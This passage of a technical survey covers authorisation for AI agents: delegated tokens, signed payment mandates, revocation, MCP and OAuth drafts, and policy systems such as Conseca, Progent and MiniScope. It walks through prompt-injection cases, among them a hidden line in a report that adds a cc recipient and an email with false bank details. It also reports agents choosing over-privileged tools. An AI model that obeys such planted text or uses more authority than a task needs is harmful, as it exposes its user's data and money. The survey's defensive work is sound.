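```

The outer "act" claim identifies the agent now acting, and the inner one identifies the agent that passed the task on. Every hand-over requires a request to the server, but the server still controls policy and can stop issuing tokens. The alternative is a credential, such as a macaroon or a Biscuit, whose permissions the holder can restrict without contacting the server. Biscuits use public-key signatures, so services other than the issuer can verify them.

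A macaroon keeps delegated authority within the original grant regardless of policy, because its holder cannot remove a condition. Under RFC 8693, the authorisation server decides the new token's scope, so the grant narrows only if the server is set up to narrow it. Under the standard, services should also treat earlier actors in the chain as information only and base access decisions on the user and the current actor. A mail provider that refused an email because a distrusted agent appeared earlier in the chain would be going beyond the standard.

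Requiring each grant to be a subset of the delegator's permissions also does not limit the total. If the assistant may send one email and gives each of two helpers permission to send one email, both grants are proper attenuations, but together the helpers can send two. An extra email hardly matters when it contains a quarterly report, but if the permission is to spend up to $400, the two helpers could together spend $800.

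### Signed mandates for purchases

A mandate is a signed record of what a user authorised an agent to do. Google introduced the best-known version in September 2025 as part of its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Suppose the owner tells her assistant to buy a document scanner by Friday for no more than $400. She signs this instruction as an Intent Mandate. The assistant finds a scanner for $370 with delivery. If she is available, she reviews the cart and signs a Cart Mandate for that purchase. South explains that for a task authorised in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the Intent Mandate's conditions.

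The signature on the cart covers a hash of its contents, so changing the item, the shop or the price invalidates the signature. In AP2's first version, the shop also signs the cart, which commits it to the offer. A machine can test only the limit and the deadline. If the owner also said "a good one for receipts", that condition stays in the mandate as text, and Bhatia and Neuman's objection to Verifiable Intent also applies here.

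Two competing schemes from autumn 2025 attach the proof to the agent's web requests or to the means of payment instead. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its web requests to the shop. The signature shows that an agent Visa recognises recently made that request to that site, which is good evidence of who is shopping but weaker evidence of what the customer agreed to. Under OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, the agent gives the shop a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The payment company enforces these limits when the shop charges the token.

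A signed mandate can be replayed because its signature remains valid however often someone presents it. If the shop's confirmation never arrives, the assistant may submit the $370 cart again. A checker that verifies only the signature and the $400 limit will approve both payments, and the owner will pay $740. The usual defence is to put a unique number in each mandate and have the checker record the numbers it has received. The dashboard example in Biometric Update handles a legitimate retry similarly, by returning the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

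Unique numbers don't help if the carts are different. Two copies of the assistant might find scanners at $370 and $350 and submit both carts at the same moment. Each check finds $400 unspent and passes, and the total is $720. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, all executives of the company ChainIT, designed a payment protocol that deals with both problems. For the scanner it would run roughly as follows:

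1. The assistant proposes the purchase. Its session credential lets it look things up and make proposals, but payment systems must reject that credential as authority to pay.
2. The system computes a hash of the exact transaction, including the payer, payee, destination account, amount, currency, expiry and a unique number.
3. It checks the transaction against the owner's grant. A new payee, a changed destination or an amount above the threshold requires a person to approve that exact hash with a biometric check.
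4. It reserves the money in one indivisible step. The remaining budget falls from $400 to $30, so the second cart fails, since 350 > 30.
5. It issues a credential for this one transaction, and the payment system uses it up when it pays.

A payment goes ahead only if ten conditions hold, including that the hash matches, the budget is reserved, the user's authority is still current and nobody has used the credential before. ChainIT has a commercial interest in the design, but the reasoning about simultaneous requests is sound and applies to any spending limit.

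A portable proof of authority cannot by itself enforce a total spending limit across shops. If a user authorises an assistant to spend up to $400, any shop can verify the signature on that authorisation without asking anyone, but the signature does not show how much the assistant has already spent elsewhere. To enforce the limit, every payment has to go through a party that keeps the running total. In OpenAI and Stripe's scheme that party is the payment company, and in ChainIT's it is ChainIT's platform or a partner's.

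### Permission for steps nobody foresaw

South and colleagues distinguish between limiting an agent's task ("draft a financial report") and limiting the resources it may use (these folders, this database). They recommend resource limits as the foundation, because ordinary software can enforce them and they hold even when someone tricks the model. But an agent can use the same resources for tasks its owner didn't intend. For example, an assistant allowed to read the reports folder and send mail for an errand could also send last year's reports to a competitor of the owner's accountant.

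Under one proposal, a language model translates a plain-language instruction into formal rules, which the user then reviews. This helps only with needs the user can anticipate. An agent asked to send a report to an accountant may find that the report is in a colleague's folder, or that the accountant now requires uploads to a portal. Authorising every such possibility in advance would conflict with the principle of least privilege, but a narrow grant would leave the agent unable to finish the task.

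An agent can ask the user for further approval through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard. The agent sends its request to the authorisation server, which prompts the user on her phone, and the agent carries on with other work until it gets an answer. The agent can check back periodically, wait for a notification that a decision is ready, or have the server send it the result directly. In an example from Help Net Security, an agent finds a flight overnight, holds the fare and sends a request showing the airline, the times and the total, and the customer approves it in the morning.

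Asking users to approve each action does not scale well. South describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget for the most clicks, which could take hundreds of separate changes in a few seconds. Nobody can review those one at a time, so users start approving them by reflex. For such cases, South proposes that the receiving service enforce a policy with fixed budgets and approved targets. That works for advertising, where the danger lies in how much money the agent spends, which is easy to measure. An equivalent limit is harder to identify for an assistant with access to someone's correspondence.

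NIST received about 650 responses to its February 2026 concept paper on agent identity, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. It has since decided to cover consumers' agents as well as those of enterprises. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, warned that policies must avoid "consent exhaustion".

Consent also becomes difficult when several people share an agent, because the token has only one "sub" field, which identifies one user. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent is allowed to read salary data because the officer is, and it can then disclose salaries to everyone in the chat. It should use only the permissions that all the members share, but South found no popular protocol that supports this.

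### Withdrawing a grant

Suppose that at 17:10, after the assistant has passed part of its grant to the mail agent, the owner revokes the assistant's access at the authorisation server. If the mail provider checks tokens offline, by looking only at the signature and the fields, it will accept the mail agent's token until 18:00, so the agent can still send the report for another 50 minutes. Senarath mentions offline checking as one way to validate a token, but also requires some way to check whether the user has revoked it. A service cannot fully do both, because it has to contact someone or receive a message to learn of a revocation.

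Delegation chains make this worse because, in South's account, when agents narrow their credentials offline, the authorisation server may not know which further agents hold one and so cannot notify them. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets services send each other security events in near real time, and a newer protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, lets a login service instruct another service to end a user's session. Both work only between services that have joined in advance.

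Until revocation is reliable, designers can limit the damage by giving credentials short lifetimes. A fast agent can still do a lot in five minutes, so South suggests also limiting the number of operations. An agent with a credential that allows one email can't use it to send a second, even if the revocation arrives late. The service then has to count uses, as it also must to enforce spending limits.

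Blackburn and colleagues keep the history of a grant separate from its current status. Their record of what the principal granted is permanent, and amendments or revocations become new linked entries. The record alone doesn't authorise anything, so the system must look up the grant's current status before relying on it. A recent signed snapshot of that status is enough for low-risk transactions, while risky ones can require a live check. This seems a sensible compromise for payments, where the payment system is already online. But an assistant that passes tasks among several small services would have to do these lookups at every step.

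### Tool servers and other organisations

The chain can break even when nobody revokes anything. MCP, the common format for calling tools, originally had no authentication. Its developers later settled on OAuth 2.1, a consolidated revision of OAuth that makes the random-secret check in the on-behalf-of example compulsory. Those rules cover the connection between the agent's software and the tool server, but the server needs a separate credential if it then has to fetch a file from another company's service. South found in October 2025 that developers often relied on custom arrangements for this. MCP's rules forbid the server to forward the token it received, which prevents one kind of misuse but means that a token identifying both the owner and her assistant may get no further than the tool server.

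MCP also made it hard to identify the programs connecting to a server. It let any program register itself automatically, which made connecting easy but created large numbers of clients that nobody could trace to a developer. One proposed replacement has each program publish a description of itself at a web address that the server can look up. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes six further refinements to the use of OAuth and OpenID Connect in the July 2026 version of MCP, covering discovery, validation and long-running work. It notes that a typical deployment may involve several tool servers, several authorisation servers and further services behind them, possibly in different organisations.

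A signature is useful only to someone who trusts the signer, and this is the basic difficulty between organisations. South's example is a financial adviser's agent that collects a customer's data from her bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single login service covers all three. An IETF draft on identity chaining lets the agent exchange one organisation's token for another's while preserving the original user's identity. A related draft does something similar for companies whose applications all accept the same corporate login service. Both drafts assume that the second organisation already trusts the first one's server. An employer can arrange that with its suppliers, but the owner of a small firm can't arrange it with every shop and portal her assistant might visit.

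A verifiable credential avoids the live connection because it is a signed document that the agent carries and any recipient can check. The recipient must still decide which signers to believe. KYAPay, another protocol South describes, combines verified identity claims with payment information so that an agent can open an account and pay at a service it has never used before. The service then has to decide whether it trusts the company that verified the claims.

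Governments have made uneven progress. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, said at a webinar in November 2026 that existing public systems were strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, only partly able to establish on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. A way to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority was still "to be built", she said. South and colleagues had asked for this permission check almost two years earlier. Finland's Suomi.fi service does part of this for human representatives by letting other services check in real time whether one person may act for another person or for an organisation.

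### The OAuth group in 2026

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so a draft's existence is little evidence of its standing. The OAuth working group adopts a few, which are then given names beginning "draft-ietf-oauth". OAuth 2.1 is one of them, and its draft 15 dates from March 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*. The group had also adopted the drafts on identity chaining and corporate logins by October 2025. Token exchange is a finished standard. Senarath's on-behalf-of draft of May 2025 was an individual submission without the status of a standard, although its central idea, recording both user and agent, uses a field from the token exchange standard.

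By mid-2026 the IETF's OAuth working group had more proposals than it could easily review. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), at a meeting on 1 June a participant, George Fletcher, presented 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation alone. He had used Claude to find and sort them. A chair replied that documents the group had already adopted would take priority, and that he wanted to see people willing to implement the new ones. Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) reports a count of more than 70 individual drafts aimed at the group by August, many of them about acting across organisational boundaries.

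Participants at the June meeting also disagreed about how much to rebuild. Fletcher argued that delegation needs more than a "sub" and an "act" claim, perhaps in layers so that simple cases stay simple. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, said OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) sets out his alternative, which verifies the agent's identity alongside the user's and requires a signature on every request, with no bearer tokens. It had three deployments in June. Others in the group wanted short-term fixes for existing systems, since replacing infrastructure could take nearly a decade. Galluzzo reports the same split among NIST's respondents, most of whom favoured gradual change.

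In September the group turned to bearer tokens. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares them to cash, because whoever holds one can usually spend it. The remedy is to bind a token to a cryptographic key, so that the software must prove it holds the key whenever it uses the token. OAuth already has one method for this, called DPoP. On 14 September the group discussed another, *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026), which uses a general standard for signing web requests and was still an individual draft in July. On 3 December Shekh-Yusef (2026), in *Cal for adoption*, asked the group whether to adopt a small addition that would let an authorisation server announce that it requires DPoP.

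Key binding would stop a thief from using an assistant's token copied from a log file, but it would not stop an assistant that follows a hidden instruction, because the assistant has the key. Blackburn and colleagues make the same point about malicious code running inside legitimate software.

How to identify AI agents was a recurring theme at IETF 127, the November meeting in San Francisco. The OAuth group met jointly with the IETF group on workload identity, which works on credentials for running software, and discussed the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the standards community has not always distinguished precisely between a piece of software and one running instance of it. Senarath's sample token identifies the agent as "agent-finance-v1", which could be a product that thousands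 of people run or the one copy that a user approved. A service that has only the product's name would have to block every copy to stop one that had been hijacked.

More precise identifiers reduce privacy. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a set price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Visits to airline websites reveal little of this, but a detailed grant sent with every request could reveal all of it, and a stable identifier would let several services combine what they know. She argues that a service can often establish that an agent has authority without learning who gave it. That conflicts with South and colleagues' requirement that a service verify the specific human user, at least where the service doesn't need the name. Their paper offers a partial solution in verifiable credentials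 that disclose only selected facts. An airline could then confirm that an agent may spend up to $600 on this booking without learning about the medical condition or the interview, though it would still need a passenger's name for the ticket.

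## Limits drawn from the user's task, 2025 to 2026

A valid token shows the mail provider that the owner authorised her assistant to send mail, but not that a particular email serves her request. Developers have tried to limit the assistant to what the request calls for in two ways. They train the model to follow the right instructions, or they turn the task into rules and have ordinary software check each tool call against them.

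### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The 2025 versions ranked instructions in a chain of command. OpenAI's rules came first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's. Text inside a web page, an email or a tool's output had no authority by default. If a supplier's invoice contains a line asking for a bank statement to be forwarded, a model that follows this ranking will treat the line as part of the invoice and won't act on it.

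OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness the foundation. A model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and people's instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what they value. OpenAI's reason is that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The owner's instructions, for example, don't cover what to do when the accountant's mailbox rejects the attachment. A model with good judgment might ask her, but she can't confirm beforehand that it won't put the file on a public sharing site.

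Agents often use more authority than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a less powerful one would have been enough.

Some models resist hidden instructions much better than others. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested several models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while some of the data they read contains an attacker's instructions. With no other defence, the attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against GPT-4o, 6.8% against Claude Sonnet 4, and 4.8% against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers fine-tuned to resist such attacks. Even at 4.8%, an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding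 at least once.

### Writing a policy from trusted text

The alternative leaves the model as it is and limits what it can do. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, designed a system called Conseca that writes a new policy for every task:

1. The developer decides which text to trust. In the prototype this was the user's request, the username, the date and time, the tools' documentation, email addresses and categories, and the names of files and folders. It excluded the contents of emails and files.
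2. A language model that receives only the trusted text writes the policy. For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may call it at all, what conditions the arguments must meet, and the reason in plain English.
3. The agent plans its work as usual, and may read untrusted text.
4. Before each call runs, ordinary code compares it with the policy. If the code refuses a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

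A hidden instruction may mislead the agent, but it never reaches the model that writes the policy. Developers can also have the user approve the policy before the agent starts work.

Suppose the owner's contacts list Dana as her accountant, and her reports folder contains a file called Q3-reviewed.pdf. A policy for her errand might be:

```
list_folder   allow when folder = "Reports"
read_file     allow when path = "Reports/Q3-reviewed.pdf"
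send_email    allow when to = ["dana@ledger.example"]
                     and cc = [] and bcc = []
                     and attachments = ["Reports/Q3-reviewed.pdf"]
any other call: block
```

The report includes a table that someone pasted from a supplier's document, and a line in it tells the assistant to copy in another address "for verification". If the assistant obeys, it proposes this call:

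```
send_email(to=["dana@ledger.example"],
           cc=["verify@payments.example"],
           attachments=["Reports/Q3-reviewed.pdf"])
```

The check blocks it because the cc field is not empty. A cleverer attacker would leave the recipients alone and change the message:

```
send_email(to=["dana@ledger.example"], cc=[], bcc=[],
           attachments=["Reports/Q3-reviewed.pdf"],
           body="Our bank details have changed. Please have
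                 the tax refund paid into the account below.")
```

This call meets every condition. Dana receives the right file from the right sender and has little reason to doubt the account number. The policy could require a fixed message, but then the assistant couldn't answer Dana's questions about the figures.

Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* proposes a second check for cases like this. Fixed rules run first, then a separate language model compares the action with written guidance about the task's purpose. The second model can turn an approval into a refusal or refer the action to a named person, but it can't overturn a refusal. This order is sensible because a mistake by the model can't widen what the rules allow. However, the paper reports no experiments, and the text of an email could mislead the second model too.

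The conditions must also be exact. Conseca's prototype uses regular expressions for them, and a pattern that only searches for Dana's address would also accept `dana@ledger.example.net`, which is at a different domain. Trusting file names also carries some risk, because a supplier chooses the name of an invoice that the owner later saves.

A policy that relies only on trusted text can be too narrow. If the folder holds three versions of the report, and only an email from the owner's partner shows which one he reviewed, the model that writes the policy cannot choose between them. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge the same limit for requests such as following whatever instructions a manager's email contains.

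### Changing the policy during a task

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues designed, allows for such requests by updating the policy as the agent learns more. Its rules resemble those in the accountant example: each one allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, forbidding rules take precedence, and a call that matches no rule fails. Suppose the owner tells her assistant to do what her partner's Thursday email asks:

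1. A language model writes policy P₁ from her request and the list of tools. It permits only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for the report to go to the accountant. The model proposes P₂, which adds reading the report, looking up the accountant and sending mail.
3. The look-up returns Dana's address, and the model proposes P₃, which limits sending to that address.
4. The hidden line in the report asks for a copy to a stranger. If the line fools the model, it proposes P₄, which adds the stranger.

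Progent then compares each proposal with the policy in force. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, tests this condition for every possible argument. Changes that narrow the set of allowed calls take effect automatically, and any other change counts as an expansion that needs the owner's approval. She would therefore see P₂ and P₄ but not P₃, and should approve P₂ and reject P₄. Between approvals the set of allowed calls can only shrink, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

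Narrowing an agent's permissions can still leave it with the wrong ones. P₂ allowed mail to anyone. If an attacker had planted a false entry in the owner's contacts, P₃ would have limited sending to the attacker's address, and the solver would have accepted the change as a narrowing. To prevent this, P₂could exclude sending mail until the look-up is complete. Permitting mail to the address would then count as an expansion, and the owner would have a chance to read the address.

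*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a stricter design for coding agents. CapScope sets a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any tool output or any of the code it will work on. This prevents text hidden in the code from influencing the ceiling, but it also means the ceiling can't be adjusted for anything useful the agent discovers there. When the agent hands a subtask to another agent, it proposes how much authority to pass on, and the second agent derives its authority from the same ceiling.

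### Finding the smallest set of permissions

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, keep language models out of the policy altogether. Their system trusts the user's decisions and each service's published list of which token scopes permit which operations. It does not trust the agent's model or anything the tools return. The agent submits its plan as a set of tool calls, and MiniScope works out the smallest set of scopes that covers them:

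minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and every call in the plan must have at least one selected scope that permits it. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. The calculation is necessary because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

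MiniScope prompts the user to approve any scope she hasn't already granted. She can allow it once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it. MiniScope then checks every call against the granted scopes and adds her real credentials only after the call passes, so the agent never holds them.

In the accountant errand, this would stop a hidden instruction to delete the owner's mail, because deletion needs a broader scope and the owner would find the request for it odd. It would not stop an instruction to email the copy to a stranger, because that needs only the scope for sending mail, which the owner has already granted. Zhu and colleagues exclude such attacks from what their system guarantees. They could add checks on recipients, but worry that more questions would burden users.

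Counting operations is also a crude way to measure risk, since permission to delete every file may involve fewer operations than permission to read a calendar. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another measure, but according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), their paper does not discuss whether the smallest set is unique. One plan might need access to all the owner's mail and another to all her files. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so someone has to decide which exposure is worse. Benchmarks can hide this difficulty. The human reviewers of ToolPrivBench, which tests whether agents choose needlessly powerful tools, discarded scenarios where the difference in privilege was ambiguous.

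### What the experiments measured

Tsai and Bagdasarian measured how many tasks an agent could still complete under a policy, while Shi and colleagues also measured how often attacks succeeded.

| System and agent's model | Measure | No policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Tasks completed, of 20 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| Progent, GPT-4o | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
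| Progent, GPT-4o | Successful attacks, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| Progent, Claude Sonnet 4 | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Progent, Meta-SecAlign-70B | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The Conseca figures are averages over five trials on a Linux computer with files and mailboxes for ten invented users. A fixed policy that banned only deletion allowed 12.2 tasks, and one that banned all changes allowed none, so Conseca prevented about as much useful work as the ban on deletion. Both policies refused steps that a task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty summary file, which left the simple agent stuck.

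That study's evidence on security is thin. Tsai and Bagdasarian planted one email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This demonstrates the idea, but one planted email is not enough to estimate an attack success rate.

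Progent's test was much larger. ASB, the second benchmark, covers ten kinds of agent and five attack templates. For the main results, Shi and colleagues set Progent to accept every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so the solver's verdict blocked nothing. The fall to 1.0% therefore mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and revised the policies that the software enforced. Without updates to the initial policy, the figure was 2.5%. It fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, but that test assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject a malicious address.

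Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, which should mean less work for the people who have to approve them. Shi and colleagues also report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On ASB, most of the failures they examined involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards one legitimate hotel over another, because their design does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as the email with the false bank details.

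Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model generated for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They compared its solver with five language models that chose scopes for the same plans. On average, the models' scopes permitted 1.04 to 2.19 times as many operations as the solver's, depending on the model and the kind of task. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the time a task took. The evaluation did not measure whether attacks succeeded.

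Six of the connectors examined, which link ChatGPT or Claude to outside services, requested more permission than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra access allowed it to change and delete email, although the interface described the connector as read-only.

These experiments measured different things, so their results can't be used to rank the three systems. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed criteria for judging such designs. They suggest assessing attacks prevented, but also wrongly refused actions, the burden on users, delay, compatibility with existing identity systems and the quality of the audit trail each design leaves.

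### How people respond to permission requests

Conseca can run without asking the user anything, but MiniScope depends on the user's decisions, as does Progent's guarantee unless Progent refuses every expansion. Existing products vary widely in how often they ask. Zhu and colleagues reported in December 2025 that Claude asked before every call to a tool server the user had added, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked only before riskier actions such as using the network. The connectors to services like Gmail asked once, at set-up.

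Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests to estimate the burden their system, MiniScope, places on users. It required confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the simulated user's habits. A user who always chose "always allow" had to answer only the first few requests, but this left the agent with every permission it had requested.

Simulated users can't show whether real people would notice an agent that goes too far. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three permission conditions using a simulated agent that took actions beyond the user's request. Yan measured how well each condition blocked those actions, how many required actions the agent completed, how many prompts appeared and how long users spent intervening. Users could write reusable rules to allow an action, deny it or ask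 each time. An "ask" rule leaves the decision until the prompt appears, so the user still has to notice the overreach.

Broader rules have a different problem, because a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. Yan cites a test with simulated users where this sometimes happened with Janus, a system that can turn one decision into a general rule.

Software could instead predict what the user would decide. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's choices about sharing data depended strongly on context, but that different groups of users chose similarly in the same context. The paper's system combines other users' choices with a language model's predictions from examples. Its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time. For people with no earlier decisions on record, its predictions were right 66.9% of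 the time, and having one to four earlier decisions improved that figure by 10.8%.

In this study, a prediction is correct if it matches what the person chose, but the study also found that people granted too much permission. An accurate system would therefore learn to grant too much as well. Participants also became less willing to grant permissions after the agent made mistakes, so a prediction based on last month's choices may be out of date after one bad experience.

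Giving users better interfaces might help more than asking them fewer questions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, which lets a user type a lasting limit in plain language, such as "never email anyone outside my contacts", and enforces it while the agent works. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 permission systems and distinguished between what the user specifies, the internal rule the system derives from it, and how the system enforces that rule. The user's limit is useful only if the system derives the right rule from it and enforces that rule correctly.

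### Rules for the whole execution path

A person may approve every step correctly and still miss what the steps add up to. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Either action may be harmless alone, but together they may be a leak. They argue that rules should therefore apply to the whole execution path. They define a policy j as a function:

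πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, Pᵢ the steps it has completed, and s\* the step it proposes next. Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read restricted data. The function returns the probability that the proposed step violates the policy. It must give the same result for the same inputs so that an auditor can reproduce each decision.

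Ordinary access control is a special case that depends only on the type of action. It returns 0 if that type is on the agent's permitted list and 1 if it isn't. Instructions in a prompt don't count as a policy under this definition, because they make violations less likely but don't block one that the agent proposes.

One of their example policies compares the most sensitive data an agent has read with the top of the scale:

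π = σₘₐₓ / σ꜀ₑᵢₗᵢₙ₉ if the next step sends data outside, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the owner's firm rates data from 0 to 5, with the quarterly report at 2 and the payroll file at 4, and blocks any step that scores above 0.5. If the assistant has read only the report, an email to the accountant scores 0.4 and is sent. If it has also read the payroll file earlier in the same task, to answer a question about overtime, the same email scores 0.8 and is blocked. A policy that checks each call separately would allow both the file read and the email, even if the email contained salaries.

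The score depends on what the agent has read, not on what the email contains. After the payroll question, a message to an outside supplier about delivery times would also score 0.8. A firm using this policy would have to approve many harmless emails or keep sensitive questions in separate tasks.

The shared record Σ is necessary when the path runs through several agents. In another of Kaptein and colleagues' examples, a bank has an information barrier between its advisory and trading sides. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, whose answer may contain related information. Both agents stay within their permissions, but the advisory agent now holds information from both sides of the barrier, which nobody could detect from one agent's record alone.

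The argument against checking each call separately applies to Conseca. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept this, because emails that are harmless individually can together flood an inbox. The argument applies less clearly to Progent, where the policy at each step depends on what earlier tools returned. Progent could withdraw permission to send mail after the assistant read the payroll file, but a language model would have to propose that change, whereas Kaptein and colleagues want a fixed rule to require it.

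Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and the working example comes from Kyvvu, the authors' own company. Kyvvu's software treats the scores as measures of seriousness, because nobody yet has enough labelled data to turn them into real probabilities. This affects how scores combine. The paper uses

v = 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ)

as the probability that a step violates at least one policy. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, which may be enough to stop an action that no single policy would stop. The formula is also exact only if the policies are independent, and two rules about confidential data usually won't be. Simple yes-or-no rules avoid most of this, and Kaptein and colleagues expect most practical policies to take that form.

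Some systems treat a person's approval as one more step in the agent's path, and a rule determines when to request it and what the reviewer sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares ways of showing reviewers the agent's earlier actions, in a study of 80 volunteers and 960 approval decisions. Two of its four interfaces contain the same facts, but one lists the earlier actions by time and the other links them to the cumulative consequence of approving the next one. If an agent had opened a payroll file and then asked to send an email, the second interface would show the file beside the email, where a hurried owner is more likely to notice it.

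Path rules also depend on how finely the software divides the path into steps. An agent that writes and runs a script can read the payroll file and send it in a single step, so the rule has no earlier step to examine. Kaptein and colleagues recommend restricting code execution or running the code in an environment that exposes each operation separately.

### Where the approaches combine

Zhou and Zhang cover most of these systems in their November 2026 survey and sort the work into four families: writing policies, establishing identity and delegation, checking actions, and controlling the flow of information. The fourth addresses the weakness in the payroll example. Systems such as CaMeL and Fides label data with restrictions and track the labels as the agent uses the data. An email containing figures from the payroll file carries the file's restriction, but an email about delivery times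 prepared without the file does not. For this to work, the labels have to be accurate and someone has to decide when restricted data may leave.

All four methods could apply to the owner's errand. A policy derived from her request would name Dana and the file, and an on-behalf-of token would identify the owner and the assistant. A check on each call would block the copy to a stranger, and labels on the data would keep salaries out of the message.

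None of this ensures that the agent chose a good plan. MiniScope finds the smallest permissions for whatever plan it receives, even if that plan uploads the report to an online converter when the laptop could have made the PDF itself. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent look first for a plan π that satisfies

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

where Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve goal g to an acceptable quality q, A(π) the permissions that a plan needs, and G the current grant. The agent would ask for more authority only if no such plan existed. It may have to look around before it can compare plans, so they suggest authorising a limited exploration first and the chosen plan afterwards.

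Combining the families also requires keeping track of who said what. The owner's partner may approve sending the report to Dana, and the assistant may then summarise his email as "report approved for release". A second agent that receives only this summary cannot apply the limit on the recipient. Zhou and Zhang propose linking each claim in a summary to its source and recording what that source has authority to decide. This gets difficult when an agent merges claims from several sources into one sentence.

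Retries are another weak point. Unique identifiers stop a simple repeat, but an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. If the mail provider doesn't confirm delivery, the assistant might upload the report to Dana's portal, and neither service would recognise the second delivery as a repeat of the first. The owner's software would need its own record that the first attempt might have succeeded.

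Zhou and Zhang also want benchmarks to measure the unauthorised actions that a policy leaves possible, as well as those an agent took during the test. An agent may finish every task without using a permission it should never have had. The accountant policy would get a perfect score on a benchmark whose attackers only tried to email strangers, but it would still let the false bank details reach Dana.

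## Agents on personal computers and in chat apps, early 2026

While researchers were testing policy systems like Conseca and Progent, many people were giving agents access to their mail and files without any such policy. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, and it spread quickly from January. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reports that it gained more than 85,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in about a week, a sign of great interest but not a count of users. OpenClaw is difficult to govern with either kind of control because the person using the agent usually owns the computer and chooses the settings, and often runs the home network.

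### From a chat message to a tool and back

OpenClaw's main program, the Gateway, runs continuously on the user's machine. It is not a network gateway, the kind of checkpoint that a company puts in the path of its agents' traffic. If the owner sends her errand from WhatsApp, it goes through these steps:

1. The Gateway receives the message through its own WhatsApp login, whose credentials it keeps on the laptop's disk. For Telegram it uses the token of a bot account.
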